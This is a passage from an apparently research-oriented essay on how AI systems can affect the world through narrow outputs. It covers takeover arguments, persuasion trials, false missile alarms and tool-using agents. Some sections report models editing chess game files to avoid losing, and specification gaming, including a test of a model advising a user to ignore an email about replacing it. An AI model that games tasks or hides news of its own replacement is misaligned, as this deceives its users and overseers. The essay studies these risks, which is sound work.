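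The frozen Go program has plenty of empowerment over the board because its stones reappear in its next input. If it upsets an opponent, it cannot sense that effect, just as the agent cannot sense the box. For the program that keeps learning from people (case B), an opponent's mood matters only to the extent that it shows in the opponent's later moves. Those moves also help decide who wins, so through them training could favour moves that happen to upset people. A language model in conversation receives much richer evidence of its effects, since the user's next message often shows what the last answer did.

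Empowerment is a capacity, so it sets only an upper limit on what an agent achieves. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) examines how well empowerment measures the power that people keep when an AI system assists them. It proves that a person who can attain a wide range of goals must have at least a certain amount of empowerment, but high empowerment does not guarantee that a person can attain many goals. Suppose the labels on a lift's ten buttons are shuffled so that none matches its floor. The buttons still carry log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, but nobody who trusts the labels reaches the floor they want. If the buttons instead controlled a thousand coloured lamps and did not move the lift at all, its passengers would have very high empowerment but no way to leave the ground floor.

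Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared empowerment with measures of goal attainment in random simulated environments that excluded both kinds of failure. The scores were correlated, but they agreed on which state was best only about half the time. A high bit count at an interface is therefore weak evidence that anybody can get what they want through it.

### Small outputs with large effects

A small number of bits is also weak evidence that the effects will be small. Suppose a program's only output either opens the floodgates of a dam or leaves them shut. The water, gates and motors are already in place, so one bit decides whether a valley floods. A one-bit false alarm on a warning screen can also set off a very large response. In both cases, the size of the effect depends on what other people have attached to the output.

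What capacity does limit is how finely a system can choose among outcomes. Imagine again that a device which picks outputs at random takes the system's place, and let q be the probability that some target outcome T then follows. If the system has n bits of output in total, then

P(T | system) ≤ 2ⁿ × q

This holds no matter how much the system knows or how well it reasons. With probability 2⁻ⁿ, the random device makes exactly the choices the system would have made, and the same consequences follow. The device therefore reaches the target at least 2⁻ⁿ times as often as the system.

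With one bit, a system can at most double the probability of an outcome compared with a random device. That is enough to control the floodgates, because a random device would open them half the time. The system can then choose whether there is a flood, but not which houses stay dry. If the target is a particular ten-digit number that would appear by chance once in ten billion times, one bit raises the probability to at most two in ten billion.

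A narrow output protects well against outcomes that random outputs would almost never produce, but gives little protection against those they would produce one time in three. Developers who want to rely on a narrow channel need to know what is attached to it, which they can't infer from the number of bits.

The protection also weakens as the number of outputs grows. One Go move can multiply the probability of an outcome by at most 361, but the limit for a whole game is 2⁶⁰⁰, or more than 10¹⁸⁰. With a limit that large, the inequality rules out almost nothing except outcomes for which q is exactly zero. A Go program cannot open the floodgates if no sequence of moves leads to their opening, and that depends on what people have connected to the board. If a person watches the board and also works at the dam, q is presumably tiny, but it is hard to show that it is zero. Even if some sequence of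 moves would open the floodgates, the program would have to know which moves to play.

### The argument from unpredictability

The inequality would hold even for a system that knew the consequences of every output, which no real system does. In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue that superior intelligence would help predict those consequences less than people expect. They are responding to the fear that AI systems with long-term goals will take control from humanity, and they accept for the sake of argument that AI will far outperform people in many fields. Their main claim is that greater skill at processing information helps less as the time horizon grows, until the best forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb.

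They use weather forecasting as a model for this. Detailed numerical forecasts beat simple ones for days and perhaps weeks, but lose their advantage after that because the atmosphere is chaotic and small errors grow quickly. If those errors double every two days, measuring the atmosphere a thousand times more accurately extends a forecast's useful range by only ten doublings, or about twenty days. Each further thousandfold improvement adds about another twenty days.

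Barak and Edelman think that companies and countries are unpredictable in a similar way. They expect AI to be much more useful as an engineer, whose designs people can test before building them, than as a chief executive, whose strategy nobody can judge for years. They also point out that an AI system with long-term plans would face people who have AI tools of their own, so they compare the system with those people rather than ask whether it would outwit people who had no help.

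Barak and Edelman's evidence about humans comes from the cognitive tests that Swedish men took on entering the army. Doctors had scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees about 0.85, and mayors about 0.6. They argue that if raw cognitive ability were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent. This is fairly weak evidence about AI, because it covers a narrow range of human ability and people choose careers for many reasons. Executives' scores also rose with company size, from 0.4 standard deviations above the mean at companies with 10 to 24 employees to 0.85 at the largest, which suggests that ability matters more in bigger jobs.

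A stronger reply is that controlling a system doesn't require predicting it far ahead. Touchette and Lloyd tested this on the logistic map, a standard example of chaos in which

xₙ₊₁ = r·xₙ(1 − xₙ)

With r = 3.7825, x moves chaotically and can't be forecast for long. At step 50 of their simulation, Touchette and Lloyd switched on a controller that changed r slightly whenever x came close to 0.7355, a value where x would stay if undisturbed. The controller held x near that value for a hundred steps without having to forecast where x would be ten steps later. When they switched it off at step 150, the chaos returned at once.

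To do this, the controller has to measure x at every step. Touchette and Lloyd showed that it needs at least enough bits per step to match the growth in uncertainty about x, which is much the same condition as in the data-rate theorem. Unpredictability is therefore a serious obstacle to plans fixed in advance, but a smaller one for anyone who can watch and correct. Barak and Edelman could answer that people can watch and correct too, so this reply to them shows that long-range control is possible, but not that AI would be better at it. The reply also doesn't help a system that can't watch, such as the frozen Go program, so the argument from unpredictability applies fully to that program.

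Commenters on the essay raised other objections. One was that an AI system needs to find only one long-term plan that gives it a significant advantage, while the essay's general considerations would have to rule out every such plan. Another was that scientists and engineers also pursue long-term goals, so the essay draws the line between safe short-term work and dangerous long-term strategy in the wrong place. The commenter's example was the Poincaré conjecture, a problem in topology. Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove it long before anyone knew whether the outline would work, and Grigori Perelman later turned it into a proof.

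Some of the essay's empirical premises no longer hold in 2026. Barak and Edelman wrote that reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards, had had very limited success outside games and other simple settings. Developers now routinely use it to train language models for mathematics, programming and work with software tools. Barak and Edelman also argued that reinforcement learning should fail on long tasks, because if every step risks a dead end, the chance of reaching a reward shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. At a risk of 5 per cent a step, only about 0.6 per cent of hundred-step attempts succeed, which leaves very little to learn from. But a model that has already learned from a vast amount of human writing makes fewer mistakes that lead to dead ends. If the risk is 0.1 per cent a step, about 90 per cent of hundred-step attempts succeed.

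The central claim about long horizons has held up better, partly because it is hard to test. Barak and Edelman expected AI to excel at work that someone can check soon afterwards, such as writing a proof or a program. A programming task that takes days still counts as short-term in their sense. Their example of a long-term goal is a strategy to maximise a company's value over the next decade, and nobody will know for years how well the AI systems of 2026 can carry out a ten-year plan.

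Chess programs give another reason to doubt how much an AI could steer through a narrow interface. AlphaZero was far stronger than any human player, yet it mostly rediscovered openings that people had played for centuries, and it lost 24 of 1,200 games to the program Stockfish. A rough estimate from chess ratings suggests that a grandmaster would beat it if it had to start without its queen. On this view, even a player with superhuman skill will lose from a bad enough position, and a narrow interface is a similar handicap.

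The estimate assumes that each missing piece lowers a player's rating by a fixed number of points, which may not be true of a program that has trained for such games. It is also unclear how far chess resembles the world. In noughts and crosses, a perfect player can't beat a careful child. The best chess programs usually win with moves that experts can follow, while Go programs changed how professionals think about the game. If this pattern continues, superhuman skill would matter more, and look stranger, in domains that allow more strategy, and the real world allows far more than Go does. Three games are weak evidence for a trend, but they fit it better than they fit the idea that people have already found most of the good moves.

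None of this applies to effects within the next few minutes. Barak and Edelman expect AI to surpass people at marketing and hacking, where results often come quickly. They are sceptical about social manipulation, because intelligence helps little in talking a dog out of a bone or a child out of a toy. But unlike the dog or the child, someone who shows a language model a Go position usually wants advice on where to play.

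## People who act on what they see on the screen

When AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, in March 2016, it chose where to play and a DeepMind employee placed the stones on the board. Nyholm (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Enhancement*, wonders whether that employee had in some sense gained the ability to beat a champion. This arrangement, in which somebody agrees beforehand to do whatever a program displays, is the simplest way for a program without an arm to move a physical object.

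Most people who read a screen have not agreed to act on what they see there. How readily they act on it depends a good deal on whether they can check the information before it matters.

### What AlphaGo changed

AlphaGo won four of the five games. At 8.5 bits a move, all its moves in the match add up to well under a kilobyte, yet some of their effects lasted for years.

In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues examined more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman Go program to compare the chance of winning after each player's move with the chance after the program's own choice. Professionals made significantly better decisions once superhuman programs existed. They also played previously unrecorded moves more often, and these new moves became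 associated with better play.

The comparison has no control group, because every professional could study AlphaGo's games. Strong programs for home use followed within about two years, so it is hard to tell how much players learned from AlphaGo and how much from training with the later programs. Shin and colleagues write only that the programs "may have prompted" players to leave traditional strategies.

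Lee said that playing Go had become meaningless to him and retired in 2019. Within days of the match, the South Korean government announced a fund of about a trillion won (roughly $860 million at the time) for AI research. By some accounts, officials were already preparing a plan and the match sped it up.

AlphaGo had a great deal of influence off the board, but it did not choose its moves to bring about those effects. The effects did depend on what it computed, since Lee would have beaten a device that played random moves. But its training favoured moves that won games, and nothing in it compared moves by their effects on a career or a national budget. People carried the effects further for their own reasons, since professionals wanted to win and the government wanted an industry.

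### False warnings of a missile attack

A few times during the Cold War, a false display led people to prepare for nuclear war. No AI was involved, but these incidents are the best evidence of what trained people do when a screen falsely shows a catastrophe.

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) watches for missile attacks on the United States and Canada. On 9 November 1979, its screens showed a massive Soviet attack. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), test software that simulated an attack had somehow got into the live warning display, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon's command centre and at the Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president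 would have commanded a nuclear war, although he was not on board.

The best-known part of the story comes from the memoirs of Robert Gates, later the US defence secretary. In his account, a military assistant, William Odom, woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then rang again to say there were 2,200. One minute before Brzezinski meant to call President Carter, Odom rang a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The aircraft certainly took off, but Odom's notes, made public in 2020, raise doubts about whether the call happened as Brzezinski described it, and Brzezinski may have combined two false alarms.

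In June 1980, a 46-cent chip failed in a NORAD computer that regularly sent out messages with the number of missiles it had detected, normally "000". The failure changed some of the zeros to twos, and the messages reported 2 and then 200 submarine-launched missiles. Bomber crews went to their aircraft and started the engines, and the airborne command post of the Pacific forces took off. *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo, records that three days later, on the day it was written, the computers produced nearly the same false information and some crews started their engines again.

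The Soviet Union had its own false alarm on 26 September 1983, when a new satellite system reported one American missile and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors the alert was a malfunction. He later explained that a real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles, and that ground radar had not confirmed any. The system had apparently registered sunlight on high clouds as the flare of rocket engines.

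In the American cases, people took reversible steps, such as starting engines, within minutes, but held off on irreversible ones. Other sensors then gave them a reason to stop. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports that in 1979 neither the radars nor the satellites that detect launches showed any sign of an attack. The matching screens at three command posts provided no confirmation of one, because all three showed the output of the same computer.

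How the displays looked also made a difference. PBS describes the missile numbers of June 1980 as seemingly random, and Petrov's five missiles looked wrong too. The 1979 display showed a recognisable pattern of attack, and it was convincing because somebody had designed it to resemble one. A system that chose its output to be believed would presumably produce something closer to the 1979 display. People who rely on false reports looking odd would then have little protection, although independent sensors would still work.

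Harold Brown, the defence secretary, warned Carter that other malfunctions might well cause more false alerts, but argued that "human safeguards" would prevent any irretrievable action. The political scientist Scott Sagan was less confident. He thought the outcome might have been worse if a false alert had coincided with a Soviet missile test or come during a political crisis, when officers were already nervous. Even the reversible steps had effects. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev sent Carter a secret letter of complaint after the 1979 alarm, and in 1980 journalists asked whether Soviet officers might see American forces going on alert and respond in kind, which a Pentagon official could not rule out.

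In June 1980, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff then ordered commanders not to raise readiness or move forces on such data without first confirming the threat, according to an official history in the National Security Archive. The new rule reduced what a false display could cause, without changing the display itself.

### Persuasion by text

Officers at a warning screen have orders to respond to it, but a language model that only writes text usually has to convince its readers before they will act. Researchers have measured how well models convince people in trials with tens of thousands of participants.

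*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports three trials with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with one of 19 language models, and rated the statement again. The researchers told the model which side to argue. A typical conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 percentage points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, and models told to supply facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. A conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. A month after participants talked to GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect remained.

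Information about the individual reader made little difference to persuasion. Models given a participant's initial view, or their age, gender and party, gained less than half a point on average. A language model's ability to guess who is writing to it may therefore help it less in political argument than many people fear.

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a separate model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the reader's opinion. The persuading model then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest prediction. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9. It added only about 0.6 points among the leading commercial models, perhaps because their drafts were more alike. Choosing one of 12 drafts takes about 3.6 bits, less than half of what a Go move can carry. This is a clear case of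 steering through text, though people built the process and chose its goal.

Some of the models' persuasiveness came with a loss of accuracy. About 81 per cent of their claims were accurate overall, but one version of GPT-4o fell from 78 to 62 per cent when it was told to pack in information. Inaccurate claims did not persuade better than accurate ones. According to *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026), the computational social scientist David Rand, a senior author, suspects that a model pushed to produce more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones.

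Rand was also a senior author on a study of voters that *Nature* published in December 2025. Its chatbots argued for a candidate in the 2024 American presidential election or the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Among about 2,300 Americans, the chatbot for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the chatbot for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. Waldron puts the Harris chatbot's effect at about four times that of traditional political advertisements in earlier elections. Opposition voters shifted by about 10 points in both Canada (1,530 participants) and Poland (2,118). Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that about a third of the effect remained a month later.

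In the American experiment, the chatbots shifted people's positions on a scale, but seldom enough to change how they planned to vote, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) gives this as a reason to doubt whether the results apply to real elections, though it isn't obvious whether knowing made participants more resistant or more attentive.

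### Models against human persuaders

Until recently, AI systems looked about as persuasive as people. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* cites a meta-analysis of 121 experiments with 53,977 participants, which found no difference between AI and humans in their effect on attitudes or behaviour, though AI was slightly worse at changing intentions. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither tailoring a message to the reader nor making it interactive clearly beat a generic message. The larger trials in *Science* also found no clear advantage from tailoring, but they did find one from conversation.

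Newer models have become more persuasive than people, at least in writing. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. On British political questions, the AI systems moved opinion 8.2 points further than random members of the public and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. They also beat 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points, although the debaters had picked the topics, were paid to prepare for eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two studies had an estimated effect above the AI average.

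The second study tested the effect of narrowing the AI's channel. Normally the AI systems replied within a second, in 294 words on average. When the researchers slowed them to about 55 words every 92 seconds, close to the debaters' own pace, the AI systems lost their advantage over the debaters, who by then had practised against the AI.

Models limited in message length and speed still moved opinion by about 10 points, compared with about 14 without the limit. Cutting the words per message by four fifths removed only about 30 per cent of the effect. The limit meaningfully reduced the persuasiveness of a very persuasive system, to the level of a well-prepared world-class debater, but that hardly makes the system harmless.

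The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted the effect very well for both people and AI, and the number of accurate claims predicted it less well. Participants were poor at telling false claims from accurate ones, and the share of false claims had almost no correlation (r = 0.05) with their sense that the other side had lied or made things up.

When the researchers surveyed participants again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. A single conversation therefore has little lasting effect, but many people talk to the same chatbot every day, and none of these trials measured the effect of months of regular conversation.

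In all of these studies, researchers told the model to persuade people, and usually told it what to argue for, so the studies measured its ability to persuade. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) points out that earlier experiments did not track how often models resort to manipulation, and that most concerned public policy and used American or British participants.

### From opinions to actions

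An opinion given in a survey has no direct effect on the outside world, so Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured what 14,779 British adults did after talking with an AI for about seven minutes. The AI tried to persuade some of them to sign a real petition, on subjects from nuclear weapons to the treatment of pigs. To sign, participants had to go to a separate page, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition. Those the AI tried to persuade were more likely to sign than people who had chatted with an AI about something neutral, by 12.8 percentage points in the first trial and 19.7 points in the second.

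These effects on behaviour had no detectable correlation with the effects on opinion. Across the 15 versions of the conversation in the first trial, the correlation between change in support for a petition and change in signatures was 0.05. Arguments full of facts changed minds the most, but of eight strategies in the second trial they were the least effective at getting signatures. Even so, they raised signing by 16.2 points. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition before, whereas the extra signatures came mostly from people who already had. The conversations therefore worked mainly by giving sympathisers an occasion to act. On this evidence, an AI system would get more done by finding people who are already willing to act than by trying to persuade those who aren't.

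Conversations with AI have also led people to give more money to charity. In the last of the studies comparing AI with expert persuaders, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Conversations with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for conversations with professional canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the same charity for seven years. About four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. This fading matters less for donations than for opinions, because the original money has already been given.

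All these actions required little of the participants, who were paid for their time. The petition trials provide no direct evidence on whether a chatbot could get someone to take a large risk or break a rule at work. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the main obstacle outside a paid survey may be getting people to have the conversation at all.

### Advisers that may be wrong

People who ask an AI system for advice find it hard to judge advice from a system more expert than they are. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposed studying this problem with chess. A player would receive advice from a program far stronger than either player. The program might be designed to make the player win or lose, and the player would know only the probability of each. The aim was to learn when the player should follow the advice.

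A simpler game of theirs shows that the answer isn't always "only to a probable friend". A prize lies behind one of N doors, and the adviser knows which. A friendly adviser names the right door and a hostile one names a wrong door. If p is the probability that the adviser is friendly, following the advice wins with probability p and guessing wins with probability 1/N, so the advice is worth taking whenever

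p > 1/N

Desperate people can have good reason to follow advice they mostly distrust. If a player must find the one right door out of ten, following an adviser who is hostile four times in five still doubles the chance of success, from 10 to 20 per cent. The same reasoning applies to someone who has almost lost a game, or a patient who has run out of treatments.

In an ordinary chess position, following advice blindly is a bad idea, and the player has to look at the moves. A hostile adviser therefore needs moves that look good but turn out badly several moves later, when it is too late to recover. Miller and colleagues point out that whether a move looks good is a fact about people rather than about chess. The frozen Go program (case A) would have no information about which bad moves tempt people. The program that keeps learning from people (case B) could find out, if anything rewarded it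 for doing so.

Even a friendly adviser's best moves may look bizarre to a human, and a hostile adviser can say anything a friendly one can. Miller and colleagues suggested letting the two advisers argue in front of the player, or limiting the player to advice he or she understands. A few members of the web forum LessWrong later tried the game with human advisers, but they played too few games to support a conclusion.

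Later experiments on advice from language models used general questions instead of chess. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave participants 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, each with two possible answers. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant and could change their answers. Depending on the group, the assistant argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. The researchers tested whether it could persuade participants in the fifth.

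When participants learned the correct answer after every conversation, a previously helpful assistant persuaded them 67 per cent of the time and a previously unhelpful one 21 per cent. Without this feedback, they could not tell from the arguments alone, even over several conversations, that an assistant was always wrong. It persuaded them 48 per cent of the time, and the assistant that had always been right persuaded them 38 per cent of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant.

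This failure is striking because, on questions with two answers, an adviser who is always wrong is as informative as one who is always right. Anyone who noticed the pattern could choose the other answer and get full marks. An adviser who is right half the time gives no information.

Participants trusted their advisers at first and lost trust only as they saw evidence of errors. In the fourth experiment, which included feedback, AI advisers persuaded participants 83 per cent of the time and human advisers 65 per cent. A record of good advice also raised trust in the AI more than in the humans. Arguing for the correct answer made advisers more persuasive only if the participant had already been confident, and made no difference when the advice was a bare hint without a conversation.

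Go players get the kind of feedback these participants needed, but slowly. A player who follows a language model's recommendation finds out at the end of the game who won, but one bad move among a hundred is hard to identify. Someone who reads the same model's advice about a diet or a lawsuit may wait years to find out whether it was right, or may never find out.

In the "AI-box" role-plays that Yudkowsky began in 2002, he played a confined AI in a text chat and several times got the other player to agree to release it. The games are weak evidence of what people would do with a real AI, because the players kept the transcripts secret and the few volunteers knew that nothing real would escape.

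### Harms linked to chatbots

There are also real cases in which people came to harm, or nearly harmed others, after conversations with chatbots that could only write text. How well the chatbot's role has been established varies greatly from case to case.

In 2025, American doctors described a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced his table salt with sodium bromide, which he bought online, and used it for three months. He developed bromide poisoning, with paranoia and hallucinations, and spent three weeks in hospital. The doctors never saw his conversation and could not say exactly what the model had told him.

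On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. A British court heard that he had exchanged thousands of messages with a companion chatbot on the app Replika, which responded approvingly when he told it his purpose. The court sentenced him to nine years in 2023. He had begun preparing before he joined the app, and the judge accepted that he had been psychotic, so the chatbot at most encouraged a plan he already had.

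Other claims come from lawsuits. In 2024 the mother of a 14-year-old boy in Florida sued Character.AI, a company that offers conversations with fictional characters, alleging that its chatbots had contributed to his suicide. The parties agreed to settle in early 2026, so there was no verdict on cause. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old in California sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicidal plans and discouraged him from turning to his family. OpenAI denied causing his death. In such cases there may be a record of what the chatbots wrote, but it is much harder to establish whether the person would have died without those messages.

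These cases could all have happened without the chatbot having a plan. Models trained partly on users' approval may tend to agree with their users, and a model that does will agree with a few people who are in a dangerous state of mind. The persuasion trials could easily miss such effects because they measured averages among paid adults who passed attention checks, over conversations of a few minutes, whereas Chail had been writing to his chatbot for weeks.

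Even rare reactions can involve many people when a system has many users. More than 700 million people use ChatGPT every week, according to a figure that Jones and colleagues cite. If one user in a million did something dangerous because of a conversation, that would be about 700 people, and a trial of 77,000 participants would probably include none of them.

### How much protection people provide

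Whether small average effects are reassuring depends on how many people an outcome needs. Suppose that each person who reads a message has a probability p of acting on it, independently of the others. If any one of n readers is enough, the probability that somebody acts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of a thousand readers independently has a one in a thousand chance of acting on what they read, the chance that at least one does is about 63 per cent. If an outcome instead requires k particular people to go along, and each does so independently with probability p, the chance that all of them do is pᵏ. For example, three officials who would each agree one time in five would all agree less than one time in a hundred.

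A text-only system with a large audience can be fairly likely to lead someone to do something rare, but it can't control who does it or when. It is much less likely to bring about an outcome that needs several specific people to act, which is why organisations often require two signatures. The outcomes that need several people are also the ones institutions guard most carefully.

The calculation assumes that people judge independently, but they often don't. Colleagues talk to each other, and an argument that persuades one may persuade another. They may also consult the same source. In the missile alarms, by contrast, officers had radars and satellites that did not depend on the faulty computer. Someone who doubts a chatbot's answer can ask a doctor, look in a book or try a different company's model, though models trained on similar text may share some of their mistakes.

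Distrust of machines seems to offer limited protection. Hackenburg and colleagues note that studies have not found that labeling a message as AI-generated makes it less persuasive. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people whose questionnaire answers showed that they enjoy thinking hard about problems were best at resisting the advisers, and flattery was the strategy most closely associated with an adviser's success. But quick feedback made a larger and more reliable difference than any of these factors, and it doesn't require people to be clever or suspicious.

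A system also has to reach the people it would persuade. Someone who doesn't want to discuss politics with a chatbot can close the window, and passwords and identity checks keep strangers, including AI systems, out of many conversations. The frozen Go program reaches only its opponent, who wants to win and will study its every move. Someone who consults a language model about Go, however, wants advice and has probably not arranged to check it. Even a friend's second opinion is much less useful if the friend gets it from the same model.

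## Software and machines that carry out a model's output

Someone who reads a chatbot's advice may doubt it, forget it or never act on it. A program connected to the chatbot's output carries out every request its developers built it to accept, usually within seconds, which removes most of the protection a human reader provides.

An AI agent is a model that uses tools such as a browser, a command line or a payment account to act over many steps. The model itself still produces only text, so its effects depend on the programs that receive that text.

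### How text becomes an action

Suppose a developer connects a language model to the heating in a house. The developer first adds a description of a tool to the model's input. It gives the tool's name, set_temperature, and the details a request must include, which are a room and a number of degrees. When the user writes that the bedroom is cold, the model writes a short structured request:

set_temperature(room: bedroom, degrees: 21)

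A separate program looks for text in this format. It checks that the tool exists, that the house has a bedroom and that 21 is within the range the developer allows, and then signals a motor to open the radiator valve. It adds the result to the model's input as text, such as "the bedroom is at 17 degrees and rising". The model then writes either another request or a reply to the user. If the model wrote the same request in a chat window without such a program, the user would see the text of the request and the valve would not move.

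If the house has five rooms and the program accepts whole-number temperatures from 15 to 25 degrees, there are 55 valid requests, so each carries at most 5.8 bits of information. A request for 90 degrees produces only an error message.

In general, let s be the state of everything connected to the program and m the text that the model writes. The program and the equipment behind it produce a new state s′ and a new input p′ for the model:

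s′ = g(s, m)

p′ = r(s′)

The model produces the text m. The developer chooses g, which determines what each text does, and r, which determines how much of the result the model receives. Leaving aside human readers and software flaws, the model cannot cause an outcome that no sequence of texts can produce through g, as with the Go program and the floodgates.

The returned result also lets the model detect a failed request and try another, which is closed-loop control in Touchette and Lloyd's sense. Barak and Edelman's argument from unpredictability is therefore weaker against an agent than against the frozen Go program (case A).

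Some programs accept a much wider range of requests than the heating controller does. A command line, for example, lets a user type commands for a computer to run. A model with access to one can do anything its account on that computer allows, including running programs it has written, so the developer can't list and check every possible request.

Limits on an agent can depend on the model's own behaviour or on the software around it. In its help page for Claude's browser extension, Anthropic prohibits Claude from trading stocks, entering sensitive data, collecting images of faces and bypassing captchas. Anthropic also describes a setup in which the password manager 1Password fills in logins directly, so that passwords and one-time codes never enter the model's input. A model trained not to enter sensitive data may still misjudge what is sensitive, but it can't reveal a password it has never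 received. Once signed in, however, the model can still use the account.

### Five interfaces

| System | What it sees | What it can change | What carries the change out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go program | The stones and whose turn it is | The next stone on the board | Game software, or a person who places the stone |
| Answer-only chatbot | The user's messages | The text on the user's screen | The reader |
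| Browsing agent | Web pages and the results of its own clicks | Forms, bookings, messages and any account it is signed in to | Websites and the organisations that run them |
| Agent with payment access | The same, plus prices and order confirmations | Who holds money and goods | Payment companies, warehouses and delivery drivers |
| Model connected to a laboratory or robot | Measurements, camera images or other sensor readings | The contents of test tubes, or the positions of objects | Pumps and motors, or technicians who follow its instructions |

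The last four systems could all use the same language model, and their interfaces overlap more than the table shows. Some laboratories and workshops take orders through websites, so an agent with a browser and a payment card can have a physical object made even if nobody has connected the agent to a machine.

### Chess through a command line

A chess engine such as Stockfish receives a position and returns a move. In 2025, Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, had language models play against Stockfish through a command line. The models could submit moves and also access the files that stored the state of the game.

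*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), which compares its own design with Palisade's, summarizes Palisade's results. In a substantial fraction of trials, OpenAI's o1-preview and o3 and DeepSeek's R1 edited the game state or other files instead of losing. These are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are not reasoning models, tried something similar only after a hint that normal play would not succeed.

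Stockfish was by far the better chess player, but only its opponents could edit the record of the game. The researchers had asked for a game of chess, but the command line they provided allowed much more than chess moves. It accepted the edits, so the opponents didn't have to break out of the interface to make them.

One objection to the experiment, raised in *Explanatory Engagement*, is that its design set honesty against achieving the goal. The results therefore show what models do in such a conflict, but not how often one arises in ordinary use. It is also debatable whether a model told to beat an opponent it can't beat, on a computer where it can edit the files, has broken a rule or solved a puzzle. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, describe the chess study as covering a single toy setting.

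The paper's own study measured specification gaming, in which a model scores well on a task through actions its developers or users did not intend, in eight settings. Every model in the study did this at least some of the time in most of the settings. Grok 4 did it most, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did it least. All of these models are older than those in general use in late 2026.

A model that outputs only one bit per email can still keep news from a user who relies on it to sort their mail. In one setting, the model decides only whether the user should read or ignore each email. One email recommends that the user replace an AI assistant. In one version, this is the assistant for the workplace chat program Slack, and in the other, it is the email assistant, which is the model's own role. The researchers measured how much more often the model told the user to ignore the email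 when it concerned the model's own replacement.

The researchers also compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The training raised the rate of specification gaming by 32 to 170 per cent, depending on the pair. The average relative increase was 301 per cent in the coding settings and 43 per cent in the others. Telling models not to exploit particular features of a task, or letting them give up on it, reduced the rate substantially, but not to zero.

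### Agents that browse and buy

By late 2026, consumers could buy agents with the third and fourth interfaces in the table. OpenAI launched its personal agents, called Dots, in September. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents*, they ran on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model, and each had its own computer in the cloud. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists scheduling meetings, arranging travel and debugging computer systems among their tasks. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they can also complete tasks on the user's computer on their own initiative.

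OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes an agent that watches several websites for suitable apartments. In another example, the agent notices that the price of a television has dropped by $300 a few weeks after the user bought it. It checks whether the shop matches lower prices and starts a refund request once the user approves. If the request meets the shop's policy, the shop's ordinary procedures return the money without the agent having to persuade anyone there.

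These agents still fail fairly often. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well models operate a computer, at a simulated speed of roughly 40 minutes a task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 per cent at roughly 75 minutes a task.

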